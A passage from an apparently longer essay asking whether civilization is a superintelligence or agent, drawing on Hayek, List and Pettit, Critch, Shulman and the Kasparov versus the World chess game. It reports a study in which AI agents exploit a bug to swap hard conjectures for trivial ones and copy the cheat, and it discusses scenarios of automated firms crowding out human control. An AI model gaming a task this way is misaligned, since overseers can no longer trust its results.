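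The remaining property is a kind of unpredictability that Yudkowsky names after Vinge. You cannot predict every move of a much better chess player, because if you could you would play as well yourself, but you can predict that you will lose. An agent with this advantage in general may find strategies you would never have considered. Yudkowsky thinks corporations mostly lack this unpredictability because they consist of people, whose reasoning other people can usually follow. He makes an exception for a company whose researchers know something about the world that outsiders do not.

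That exception applies to civilization far more often. Everyone is an outsider to nearly all of its research, and nobody in 1900 could have listed the technologies of 2000. But much of civilization's unpredictability is not evidence of intelligence, just as our inability to forecast next month's weather is not evidence that the atmosphere is intelligent. We can't predict the chess player's moves, but we are confident of the result. With civilization we are usually unsure of both, although we can be fairly confident about some results, such as computers becoming cheaper.

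### Why not compare it with one person?

So far the critics have chosen the standard for superintelligence, and defenders can reasonably ask why it should be that one. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass "any man however clever", and Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence refers to the cognitive performance of humans, without mentioning civilizations. If a single machine designed a new airliner from nothing, few people would refuse to call it superintelligent because Boeing could have done it too. A commenter in *Superintelligence 5* thought that present-day humanity was clearly superintelligent relative to individuals. Another was puzzled that Bostrom seemed to use a different standard for collectives than for everything else, and asked why a threshold that keeps moving should matter.

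The DeepMind report unexpectedly supports the defenders here. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of artificial superintelligence, somewhere between what they call AGI and ASI. Nobody is an expert in everything, so such a system would exceed every individual in breadth. Civilization does too, because it includes all human experts. It isn't artificial in the relevant sense, but if breadth is enough to make a machine superintelligent, it is hard to see why it should not be enough for civilization.

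The critics' choice of baseline depends on what they want to find out. Bostrom wants to know what would happen if something appeared that could outperform everything already here, so he has to use civilization as the baseline. The commenter who called humanity superintelligent made this point by imagining a machine built in 2100 that far surpasses the people of 2014 but looks stupid beside the people of 2100. Bostrom would have little reason to worry about that machine. Someone asking a different question, such as why people in cities live longer than hunter-gatherers, would learn more by comparing individuals with and without a civilization around them.

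Either standard is therefore acceptable if it is used consistently. Someone may call civilization superintelligent because it exceeds individuals, but they cannot then assume that it has the properties Bostrom or Genewein and colleagues attribute to systems that exceed civilization.

### Is there a single scale?

All of this assumes that one system can be more intelligent than another overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we have no good way to rank systems like this. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Since there are many possible goals and environments, a system can do well with some and badly with others, and there is no correct way to weigh them.

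To show the difficulty, they imagine someone who lists every type of cognitive task, weights each by importance, measures a system's performance on all of them, and combines the results into one number. Model X might give the system a score of 3.56. An about equally plausible Model Y, with a different list and different weights, would give a very different score. Human performance is not a neutral standard either. People are good at learning languages and bad at long arithmetic, and a standard based on them rewards whatever they happen to be good at.

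Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than most people at others. Civilization seems at least as strange. It can build a 747, but before computers it could play chess only about as well as its best player, and it can take years to make a decision that one person would make in an afternoon. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a few surprising errors do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. If they are right, corporate blunders are weaker evidence against superintelligence.

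But one can sometimes rank two systems without any weights. If one student gets higher marks than another in every subject, she has done better overall however much each subject counts. Definitions of superintelligence rely on this kind of comparison, because they require the system to be far ahead in virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to allow for this when they say a hypothetical superintelligence would have no significant intellectual deficits compared to humans, although they think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely.

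Compared with individuals in this way, civilization does well but not quite well enough to count as a superintelligence. It can usually match any person at any task by leaving the task to that person, provided it finds the right person and doesn't interfere. At parallel tasks, such as designing airliners, it far exceeds any individual. At serial tasks, such as writing a novel, it often only matches the best individual, such as Proust, whereas a superintelligence would have to greatly exceed him. So whether civilization far exceeds individuals at "nearly all" cognitive tasks depends on how many of the tasks on the list are parallel. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies again here, because there is no correct list. An aircraft manufacturer's list would make civilization look much more superintelligent than a novelist's would.

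## The view that civilisation optimises without having goals

Civilization may not be trying to do anything, however well it performs. According to a third position, large social systems find solutions that nobody worked out and push the world in definite directions, but nothing in them represents the outcome as a goal.

People who take this view accept that the people and organisations within a civilization have goals. A farmer wants a good harvest, and Boeing's directors want to sell airliners. But goals like these concern small parts of what happens, and the overall result need not be anybody's goal. For example, Latin became French without anyone intending it, because speakers who wanted their neighbours to understand them made small changes that added up to a new language over several centuries.

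### Hayek's tin

The best-known example comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) points out that nobody has all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of it concerns particular times and places. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full. A planning board could not collect such knowledge from everybody and send out instructions in time. He therefore had to explain how people fit their plans together without a board, and he used tin as his example.

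Suppose that tin becomes scarcer, either because a source of supply has failed or because somebody has found a new use for it. Hayek thought it significant that it doesn't matter which. With some invented details, the rest goes like this:

1. A few traders hear the news first. They offer more for the tin that is still on sale, and its price rises.
2. A company that makes food cans sees the higher price. It has no idea why tin costs more, but it starts using a thinner coating, and sells some of its soup in glass jars instead.
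3. The extra demand for glass raises the price of glass, so a cosmetics firm that has never bought any tin changes to plastic bottles.
4. Scrap dealers find that old tin is now worth collecting, and part of the shortage disappears.

Hayek called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people use less tin although nobody has ordered them to and perhaps only a handful of them know the cause. He compared a producer who follows prices to an engineer who watches a few dials. One mind with all the information could conceivably have reached the same solution, but no such mind existed.

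Everyone in the example has a goal, such as keeping costs down, but nobody has the goal of saving tin. The price does not supply that goal either. It registers how scarce tin is compared with other things, but unlike the setting on a thermostat, it doesn't specify a level that anything should return to. (Governments later tried to add a thermostat. From 1956 the International Tin Council bought and sold tin to keep the price within an agreed range, and in 1985 it ran out of money.)

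It seems fair to call this optimisation, since the market responds to many disturbances by moving scarce materials to where people will pay most for them. Those people are not always the ones who need the materials most, and Hayek claimed only that buyers move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly. The example also shows no lasting direction, because if the mine reopens, the price falls and soup makers return to using cans.

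### Many ends and no single ranking

Hayek went further in a 1968 paper, *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (IEA, 2016). He thought the word "economy" misled people because it covers two different things. A household or a firm is an economy in the strict sense, since somebody arranges its resources to serve a single ranking of ends, such as mending the roof before paying for a holiday. The market as a whole contains many such economies but isn't one itself. Hayek proposed calling it a *catallaxy*, from a Greek verb meaning both "to exchange" and "to turn from enemy into friend".

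In a catallaxy, one family mends its roof, the family next door goes to Spain, and the builder spends his earnings on a motorbike. Each of them has a ranking, but the market serves all three without anyone having decided whether roofs matter more than motorbikes. Hayek added that nobody knows all the ends that people in a market pursue, including the economists who study it. (Whether one could combine everybody's rankings into a single ranking is a separate question, on which economists have proved some discouraging results.)

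People with no purposes in common can belong to the same catallaxy because they only have to accept the same rules, such as those of property and contract. Hayek accepted that some of their purposes may be "wholly absurd". For example, a man who buys garden gnomes helps to pay the wages of pottery workers, even though they may think his purchases foolish.

Hayek did offer a standard for judging the market when he wrote that competition "aims at" a state in which people produce whatever they produce at the lowest possible cost. An observer applies this standard, much like the rewards in Legg and Hutter's coin-tossing game, rather than it being a goal that producers share. Each producer tries to lower his own costs and would welcome a rise in his rivals' costs.

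Hayek also drew the political conclusion that nobody can or should make a catallaxy serve a single ranking of ends. One can accept his description of markets without accepting this conclusion. The claim that nobody can do it seems too strong, because governments have come close in wartime. In February 1942 American factories stopped making cars for civilians and turned to tanks and aircraft engines, because the government had decided that these mattered more. Hayek could reply that the market had to that extent become an organisation. But then the lack of an overall goal is a matter of degree, and a society can acquire one fairly quickly.

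### Design without a designer

Natural selection is the usual model for a process that produces good designs without aiming at them. Suppose birds eat the moths they notice on a tree trunk. Most of the survivors resemble the bark, and their offspring tend to resemble it too. After enough generations the moths are very hard to see, although nothing in the process represented a well-hidden moth.

Hayek thought social theorists had this kind of idea first. The IEA paper quotes the biologist Garrett Hardin, who found the principle of negative feedback in Adam Smith's "invisible hand". Hayek also explained many moral and legal rules by something like selection. He thought people followed these rules long before they knew what they were good for, and that the rules spread because groups that had them held together better than their competitors. He thought people came upon the price system in a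 similar way, without understanding it.

It is unclear how much this explains about society. Bagg, a political theorist, thinks it quite likely that Darwinian principles apply to social change, but argues that even if they do, social scientists would not need to change their practices much. The comparison also fails in two ways that matter here.

First, people can anticipate future needs, whereas natural selection cannot preserve a trait because it will be useful in a thousand years. If traders expect a tin mine to close next spring, they buy tin now. This raises the price before the shortage begins, so can makers start to use less tin while it is still plentiful.

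Second, people can redesign institutions on purpose. One morning in September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Selection by small steps could hardly have achieved this, because a country where a tenth of drivers keep right is much more dangerous than one where all or none do. According to Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, the economist Carl Menger similarly held that common law, which grew up without a plan, had often harmed the common good and that legislation had often improved it. He thought an institution's unplanned origin was no reason to approve of it or condemn it.

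Hayek could accept the Swedish example, because he held that an unplanned order may rest partly on imposed rules. The government decided which side of the road people drove on, but not where they went. Still, when a legislature changes a rule for a whole country, something in that country represents an outcome and acts to bring it about. The claim that a society has no goals is therefore easier to defend for the world as a whole than for Sweden.

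### Directions that nobody chose

Hayek's tin market has no lasting direction, but several later writers argue that other social processes do. They mostly attribute that direction to competition, although they disagree about where it leads.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described one such process in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, named after an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice children. In a competition for one thing, somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice do well, and the others have to copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up.

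Suppose a town has ten bakeries, all closed on Sundays, each selling 600 loaves a week. One opens on Sunday and takes customers from the others, so they open too. If the town eats no more bread, each bakery ends up selling 600 loaves a week again, but over seven days instead of six, and no baker has a day off. By Alexander's argument, the bakers can then lose their evenings in the same way, because competition pushes them towards giving up anything that does not help them compete.

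The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that competition makes societies adopt technologies they might have preferred to do without. He said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door and that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore an invention at first, but if one gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Japan's rulers had kept most Westerners out for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Within about twenty years the country had steamships, a railway and a conscript army.

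Dafoe claims that civilization moves towards whatever gives a group an economic or military advantage. This need not be bad for the people in the group, since a country can gain an advantage by educating its children. The claim is more plausible for large groups over long periods than for small groups over short ones. For example, a religious community can do without cars for generations if the army of the country around it protects it.

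The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, applies selection to firms. He starts from the view of several schools of economists that firms in capitalist markets tend to maximise their growth. One might explain this by the ambitions of their managers, but Pueyo thinks that explanation insufficient. Growth depends heavily on *retained earnings*, the money that a firm keeps after paying everyone else, so firms that keep more of it should come to dominate. For all the firms in an economy together, he writes retained earnings as

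RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is what the firms produce, w is the wage and L is the amount of labour. K is capital, i is the rate at which firms pay households for it in dividends and interest, and δ is the rate at which it wears out. The last term, g, is net taxes. Apart from wear and tear, everything firms subtract from F goes to people or to governments.

To see how selection would work, suppose two firms start with the same capital and earn 20 per cent a year on it after wages, depreciation and taxes. One pays three quarters of these earnings to its owners and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other pays out a quarter and grows by 15 per cent. After ten years the second firm is about two and a half times as large as the first. If this continues long enough, most of the economy will consist of firms that pay their owners little, even if no manager ever thinks about the economy as a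 whole.

Pueyo takes this to an extreme in a thought experiment about superintelligent machines in an economy with almost no political constraints. Firms that pay profits to households lose out to firms that have no effective owners or belong only to other firms, and payments to households fall to zero. In his account, the goal of growth comes from competition between firms, not from a mistake in programming the machines. But his assumptions remove most of what holds this process back today, such as taxes, labour law and shareholders who can dismiss the board. A firm that pays good dividends can also raise money by selling new shares, so its growth depends less on keeping its earnings.

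Nate Hagens, who writes about energy and economics, describes the world economy as a superorganism that seeks energy. In his account, people, companies and countries all pursue financial gain, which depends on using energy, so together they use more and more of it. Hagens thinks the whole is mindless, although the word "superorganism" suggests a creature with desires of its own. The mechanism he describes requires only that its members seek gain.

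In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) calls processes like these *robust agent-agnostic processes*, which tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His simplest example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks at the front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea and comments online as tkgilbert, says that roles explain such processes better than particular agents do. To understand a market, for example, one would ask whether it has monopolies and unions before asking what any one firm is likely to do.

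The restaurant is an odd example of a process without a goal, because everyone in the group wants to get there. Critch's main example fits better. Companies start to automate their management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, until they use up resources that people need to live. The outcome is the same in a second version, where the companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in a third, where the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed.

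Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which he compares to a control loop because it keeps favouring faster production, whoever does the producing. The process leads to more automation and less human control, but he says he does not want to treat it as an agent. Its robustness is less certain than the three stories suggest, because Critch wrote them and chose their endings. If he is right, restraining one company would achieve little because another would take its place, and reducing the pressure on all companies would be more useful.

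### Is this just what people want?

Perhaps these directions are only the sum of what people want. The world uses more energy because people like warm houses and fresh fruit in winter. Competition can force a firm to produce more, but it does not make anyone value production for its own sake, and most of what firms make ends up with people who were willing to pay for it. If the directions are only this sum, we can explain them by ordinary human goals, and talk of the economy's own direction adds nothing.

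Alexander raised a similar objection to one of his own ideas. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, and an automated fund buys its shares. Eventually it stops supplying private motorists and makes batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company went the same way, the economy could keep growing without serving anybody.

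He then asks how such an economy could come about. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones could sell to earlier ones, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer. Two companies could form a closed loop if one used mining robots to make steel from ore and the other used the steel to make mining robots, each taking the other's product as payment. But nobody would have a reason to set this up, so it would have to happen by accident.

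He also worries about a more gradual kind of accident. There might be a hundred companies between a mine and the final customer. If each met 99 per cent of what the next one wanted, and the errors never cancelled out, the customer would get only 37 per cent of what he wanted. But real errors often cancel out, and a customer served that badly will usually shop elsewhere. Alexander himself did not expect the future to look like this.

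The better reply to the objection comes from cases where every participant dislikes the result. The bakers do not quite fit, because their customers may like having fresh bread on Sundays. Scientists competing for grants come closer. Suppose a hundred scientists apply for twenty grants, and each spends two more weeks on the application than last year to stay ahead of the others. There are still only twenty grants, and the scientists have lost nearly four years of research time in total. Unless the longer applications help the funder choose better projects, the funder has lost as well.

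"What people want" can mean what each person chooses, given what everyone else is doing, or what they would choose if they could all decide together. The scientists want the extra two weeks only in the first sense. So the objection is right that people's wants are enough to explain the result, but it doesn't follow that anybody wants that result. Critch has defended his stories in much the same way. The board of each automated company would like the software to consult it more often, but consultation slows the company down, so each board gives up being consulted while wishing that all the others would stop doing so.

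This reply supports the view that civilization has tendencies without goals, but not the idea that the system wants something its members don't, because "Moloch" is a name for what happens when people fail to reach an agreement, and that failure has no aims.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. Alexander's critics object that he reasons as if competition were nearly perfect, so that anyone who keeps a value that puts them at a disadvantage is soon driven out. Most people face weaker competition than that. A baker with loyal customers can close on Sundays and stay in business, and if all the bakers want a day off, they can ask for a law. German law still keeps most shops closed on Sundays. But such a law needs an authority over all the competitors. States have no such authority above them and have to rely on treaties, which makes the competition that Dafoe describes harder to stop.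 In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they almost completely succeeded. They signed their first climate treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions are much higher now.

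## The view that civilization is, or could become, an agent

The governments that agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer had an outcome in mind, and they changed what their countries did to reach it. They were much more like the driver who leaves the motorway early than like the river. Some writers think that civilization as a whole already acts this way to some degree, or could come to. To judge their claim, we need to know what makes a group an agent rather than just a lot of people who each have goals.

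### What makes a group an agent

A *group agent* is an organised group that forms and acts on its own judgements and aims through a decision procedure. The best-known account comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), their 2011 book sets three conditions for any agent, human or not: it must have beliefs about how things are, have desires or preferences, and be able to act on the two together. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and therefore goes there.

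A company can do something similar. If its accounts show that a factory is losing money and its policy is to make a profit, it closes the factory. List thinks we should take this description literally, rather than as shorthand for what the directors believe and want. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has the property.

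Treating the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as a group with its own goals would explain nothing. Even cooperation isn't enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike act together, but in List's view the agents are still the individual workers.

A sceptic can reply that a firm's goals are only a convenient summary of what its members do. The results when people vote on connected questions are better evidence that a group can have a view of its own.

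### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use an example from legal scholarship. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. They vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
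| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. This is the *discursive dilemma*, and it arises because only Judge 3 is in the majority on both premises.

List and Pettit proved that the problem goes well beyond courts. Suppose a procedure gives every member equal weight and settles each question in the same way, from the members' votes on that question alone. It cannot then turn every possible combination of consistent individual judgements into a complete and consistent set of group judgements. (The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a related theorem about preferences.)

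So a court that wants to be consistent has to ignore some of its majorities. It could vote only on the two premises and deduce the verdict from them. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't.

In another of their examples, a group makes a decision that every member opposes. Three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device to prevent electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger were serious, the device effective and the loss of pay bearable. One doubts the danger, another doubts the device, and the third cannot afford the loss, so all three oppose the plan. Yet each condition is accepted by two of the three, and if the company follows these majority judgements, it buys the device.

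Some philosophers doubt that this gives the group a mind of its own, because members can vote strategically. Judge 1 thinks there was no breach and may want the defendant to go free. If he pretends to doubt the contract as well, the majority rejects the contract and the court clears the defendant. To predict the verdict, we would then need to know what the judges wanted. This is a reasonable objection for small committees whose members can see where each vote leads, but it is weaker when the connected decisions are months apart. A party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June has already limited what it can consistently promise in September, and few members will have planned their January votes with September in mind.

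### From a firm to civilization

Boeing meets all three conditions fairly well. It has accounts and test reports, it aims to sell airliners at a profit, and it has the staff and money to act on its decisions. When its departments disagree, somebody has the authority to settle the matter.

A state usually meets the conditions for agency too. Its citizens may disagree about nearly everything, but List doesn't think this matters as long as we still need to treat the state as an agent to explain what it does. The condition a state is most likely to fail is consistency. For decades the US government supported the price of tobacco while warning people not to smoke. Firms can be just as inconsistent, but they are more likely than states to go bankrupt as a result.

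The United Nations makes judgements, through resolutions and official statistics, and its Charter gives it aims, the first of which is to maintain peace. It mostly lacks the capacity to act on that aim. It has no army of its own, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto binding measures. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. A week later the General Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply. UN bodies do better at narrower tasks such as feeding refugees, so some of them may be group agents even if the whole organisation is a poor example of one.

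Civilization has far more power than the UN, but it fails the condition about aims. Like Hayek's catallaxy, it contains billions of aims and has no procedure for ranking them. For example, nobody can decide on behalf of civilization how much extra warming to accept in exchange for cheap petrol. Civilization does somewhat better on beliefs, because scientists can settle disagreements in ways that most people eventually accept, but nobody can work out what to aim at from science alone.

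### The global brain

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks the missing organisation is forming by itself. *The Global Brain FAQ* defines the *global brain* as the network of all people, together with the computers and communication links that connect them. This network is supposed to solve problems, discover ideas and make decisions, although no person, organisation or computer controls it.

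Lacking a controller does not rule out agency, since no single neuron controls a brain either. It is harder to say what the network decides. Parts of it reach joint judgements. Wikipedia's editors, for example, have to agree on one article about the shape of the Earth, and they have rules for resolving disputes. The internet as a whole has no such rules, and people who think the Earth is flat can publish their views alongside everyone else's.

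Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, suggests that the market could act as a control system distributed across society. But a control system needs a setting to return to, and Hayek's tin market had no such setting for its price. Any such settings would presumably have to come from what people want, which differs from person to person.

The comparison may have limits. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* calls the term a metaphor, and some of Heylighen's colleagues do not think that intelligence requires a fixed aim. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) describes how two researchers at the Global Brain Institute define intelligence by self-organisation and open-ended development instead of the pursuit of reward. The global brain might well be intelligent in that sense, but without aims it would not be an agent in List's sense.

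### Superorganisms of copied minds

The members of a group would disagree less if they were copies of one another. Three copies of Judge 3 would all vote the same way, so their majority would be as consistent as he is.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a paper written for the institute that is now MIRI, Shulman (2010) considers what such groups might become. A *whole brain emulation* is software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has made one, but it would be as easy to copy as any other program. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for aims they share.

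An employer could save an emulated accountant one morning when she is rested and alert, then start a fresh copy from that save for every short job and delete it when the job is done. Every client would get her at her best, and Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour. Most people would rather escape than be deleted, but a member of a superorganism would accept it, as a soldier may accept death for her country. Regular deletion also gives the copies no time to drift from their original values.

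Competition would favour such groups. If copying is cheap, people will keep making copies until an emulation earns just enough to rent its hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers. A country could ban the practice, but it might fall behind countries that did not. Competition in Shulman's account thus produces large agents with very definite aims, whereas in Critch's stories about automated companies it produces a direction that nobody aims at.

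These agents would still have to deal with one another. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory to check that everyone was keeping to a treaty. They could then return the inspectors to a state saved before the inspection, so that nobody took military secrets home. By extending such arrangements, they might form a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Shulman thinks they would have good reason to try, because unrestrained competition could push them into altering their own minds in dangerous ways, or change their values beyond recognition before they succeeded.

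Shulman calls the paper a very brief sketch, and much of its argument depends on whether copies of people would accept deletion. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But as he notes, the survey asked about a person's successor, not about a copy that already exists beside her. Someone might be willing to step into the machine but unwilling to die just because a copy of her is doing well. An employer would need only a few people who would accept deletion, though, since it could copy them as often as it liked.

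AI agents are already easy to copy, and Genewein and colleagues expect that collectives of AGI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and aims distinct from those of their members. Some collectives might be centralised. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management. In others, specialised agents would trade with one another through auctions and prices. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if specialisation makes AI agents more efficient, the agents will have to cooperate, and that group agency may easily emerge from this cooperation.

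That seems too quick. A market of specialised AI agents might be no more of an agent than Hayek's market for tin, and List's strikers show that a group can cooperate closely without becoming an agent. A group may also have no way of reaching a decision, as in a study that Genewein and colleagues describe. A group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One of them found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial problem, and others soon copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers thought that the objectors could have stopped the cheating if they had had some institutional means of punishing it.

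### Virtue and autonomy

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, asks whether human beings could form a civilization with virtues such as patience and prudence, even though they can't avoid disagreement by copying themselves. He takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares humanity to an adolescent whose power is growing faster than its wisdom.

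A group might count as patient because most of its members are. Sandberg is more interested in virtues that only a group can have. Scientists as a body can correct their mistakes even if individual scientists are stubborn, because others will check their results. However, most accounts of virtue require more than good outcomes. A market may make a country richer, but if the traders are not trying to do this, it would be odd to call the market generous.

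A civilization has to be able to choose before it can have virtues. One objection is that history follows general laws whatever individuals do, much as the pressure of a gas does not depend on the path of any one molecule. Sandberg replies that small events can have very large effects. The Bretton Woods system, which made the dollar the world's reserve currency, came out of a single meeting in 1944, and chance affected what happened there. This is a good answer to the claim that history is fixed, but weaker evidence that civilization chooses, because it shows that a few hundred delegates could change the world economy, not that the world decided to change it.

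Sandberg defines *autonomy* as control over one's actions through rational reflection. He thinks humanity has little of it because states have no common authority above them. But he thinks it has more than it had a few centuries ago, and he mentions the ozone agreement and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as signs of what is possible. He doesn't think autonomy requires a world government. A person can be autonomous despite conflicting impulses, and a civilization might be too if it could reliably reflect on its reasons and act on them.

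### Choosing the future

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* asks what would have to be true for an *evolutionary future* to happen, meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi uses the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had decided that this was a good idea.

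He gives three conditions, any of which could prevent such a future:

1. A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that people do not want.
2. States or other powers could coordinate strongly enough to achieve the same thing by agreement.
3. Defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least the probability that all three will be absent. Suppose the chance of no world government is 70 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination without a world government is 60 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage without either is 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives a probability of at least 21 per cent for an evolutionary future. These invented figures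 illustrate Assadi's point that one has to be very confident of at least one condition, or fairly confident of several, to dismiss the possibility.

One could object that competition does not seem so powerful today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. He replies that technology now changes too fast for selection to eliminate such practices, but that selection may have time to do so if progress slows.

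Only the first condition would clearly make humanity a group agent. The second might, if the agreements included a lasting procedure for making decisions. Under the third, a thousand communities could each live as they chose, with strong barriers between them, and nobody would need to decide anything for humanity as a whole.

### Does "humanity" ever decide anything?

Assadi also allows that humanity would have chosen its future if "some group of humans" decided what goals to give to AGI systems that then ran the world. Apparently even a dozen people would be enough. The obvious objection is that "humanity" here means whoever is in charge, and that saying humanity decides treats a crowd as a person. It can also spread blame unfairly. If humanity chose to burn coal, then a herder in Niger chose it along with the owner of a power station. Philosophers were long suspicious of group agents, partly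 because totalitarian governments had claimed to speak for a whole nation as if it had one will.

Defenders of this view can point to the eradication of smallpox. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, in which most of the world's governments had a vote, resolved to eradicate the disease. The World Health Organization stepped up the campaign in 1967, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War. Health workers reported cases, and where mass vaccination was not working, teams concentrated on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Unlike the change from Latin to French, which nobody planned, the campaign had an aim, and people judged how far they were from it and changed their methods when those judgements showed that they were failing.

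The agent in this case was the World Health Organization together with its member states. Most people alive at the time had no part in the decision, but that alone doesn't rule out civilization as an agent, since most of Boeing's employees have no part in its decisions either. A more serious difficulty is that eradication was easy to agree on, because every country gained from it. In List and Pettit's example, the three employees' group could override them and spend their pay rise even when all three would have preferred to keep it. No global body can override even a moderately powerful state in this way. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2002. In 2011, when it was going to miss its target by a wide margin, it announced that it was leaving, and it faced no penalty.

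## When groups outperform their best members: the evidence

A group can solve problems well without being an agent, and its problem-solving is easier to test than its agency. Researchers give the same problem to groups and to individuals and see who does better, but the result depends a good deal on which individuals they compare the group with. A group may beat its average member just by ignoring its worst ideas, but beating its best member is much harder.

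*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of psychological research on human groups. Groups usually beat their average member, and they reliably match their best member if they know who that is. They can also outperform their best member, mainly on problems where one member can show the others that an answer is right.

### Pooling what people know

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues (2006) gave students a code in which each letter from A to J stood for a different digit. On each turn the solver proposed a sum such as A + D, saw the answer in letters, and guessed what one letter stood for. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone, but pairs did about as well as the better of two individuals. The puzzle suits groups because anyone can check a piece of reasoning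 once someone explains it.

Michaelsen, Watson and Black (1989) reported a more striking result from university courses, where 97 per cent of 222 student teams scored higher on tests than their best member. But a team can do this without any new insight. Suppose two students can each answer seven questions out of ten, but not the same seven. If each recognises when the other is right, together they can score up to ten. Tindale and Larson (1992) objected that the teams may have solved only problems that at least one member could already solve.

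The objection is fair, but pooling of this kind is a large part of what civilization does, for example when it designs an airliner.

### Kasparov against the World

Chess is harder to divide up, and Yudkowsky uses it on Arbital as an example of work where adding people helps little. On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, began an online game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each turn, four players aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move. Anyone could debate the recommendations on a bulletin board, and the World played the move with the most votes.

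An online crowd had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov in 1996, but this one did much better. On the tenth move Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, found a queen move that appeared in no recorded game, and it won 53 per cent of the vote. She also kept a tree of everyone's suggestions and the replies that refuted them, so people stopped repeating one another's work. Stronger players began to send her their ideas, including Alexander Khalifman, who won one of the two rival world titles that summer. On move 18 the other three advisers all recommended a knight move, but the voters chose a subtle pawn move that Khalifman had found and Krush supported. The voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

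Computers have since shown that the position after move 50 was a draw. The World made its losing mistake on move 54, and this time Krush had recommended it. Another adviser, the grandmaster Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a move that would have kept the draw. After 62 moves and four months, Kasparov announced a forced checkmate, and 51 per cent of voters chose to resign.

Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Making him work that hard was impressive for a team of mostly amateurs, but voting alone does not explain it, since Karpov's opponents had voted too. The World also had someone who collected the arguments and threw out the bad ones. It is hard to say whether the World played better than its best member, because that member may have been Khalifman. This was also only one game, and both sides had help. The World used chess programs, while Kasparov consulted two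 other players and read the World's bulletin board.

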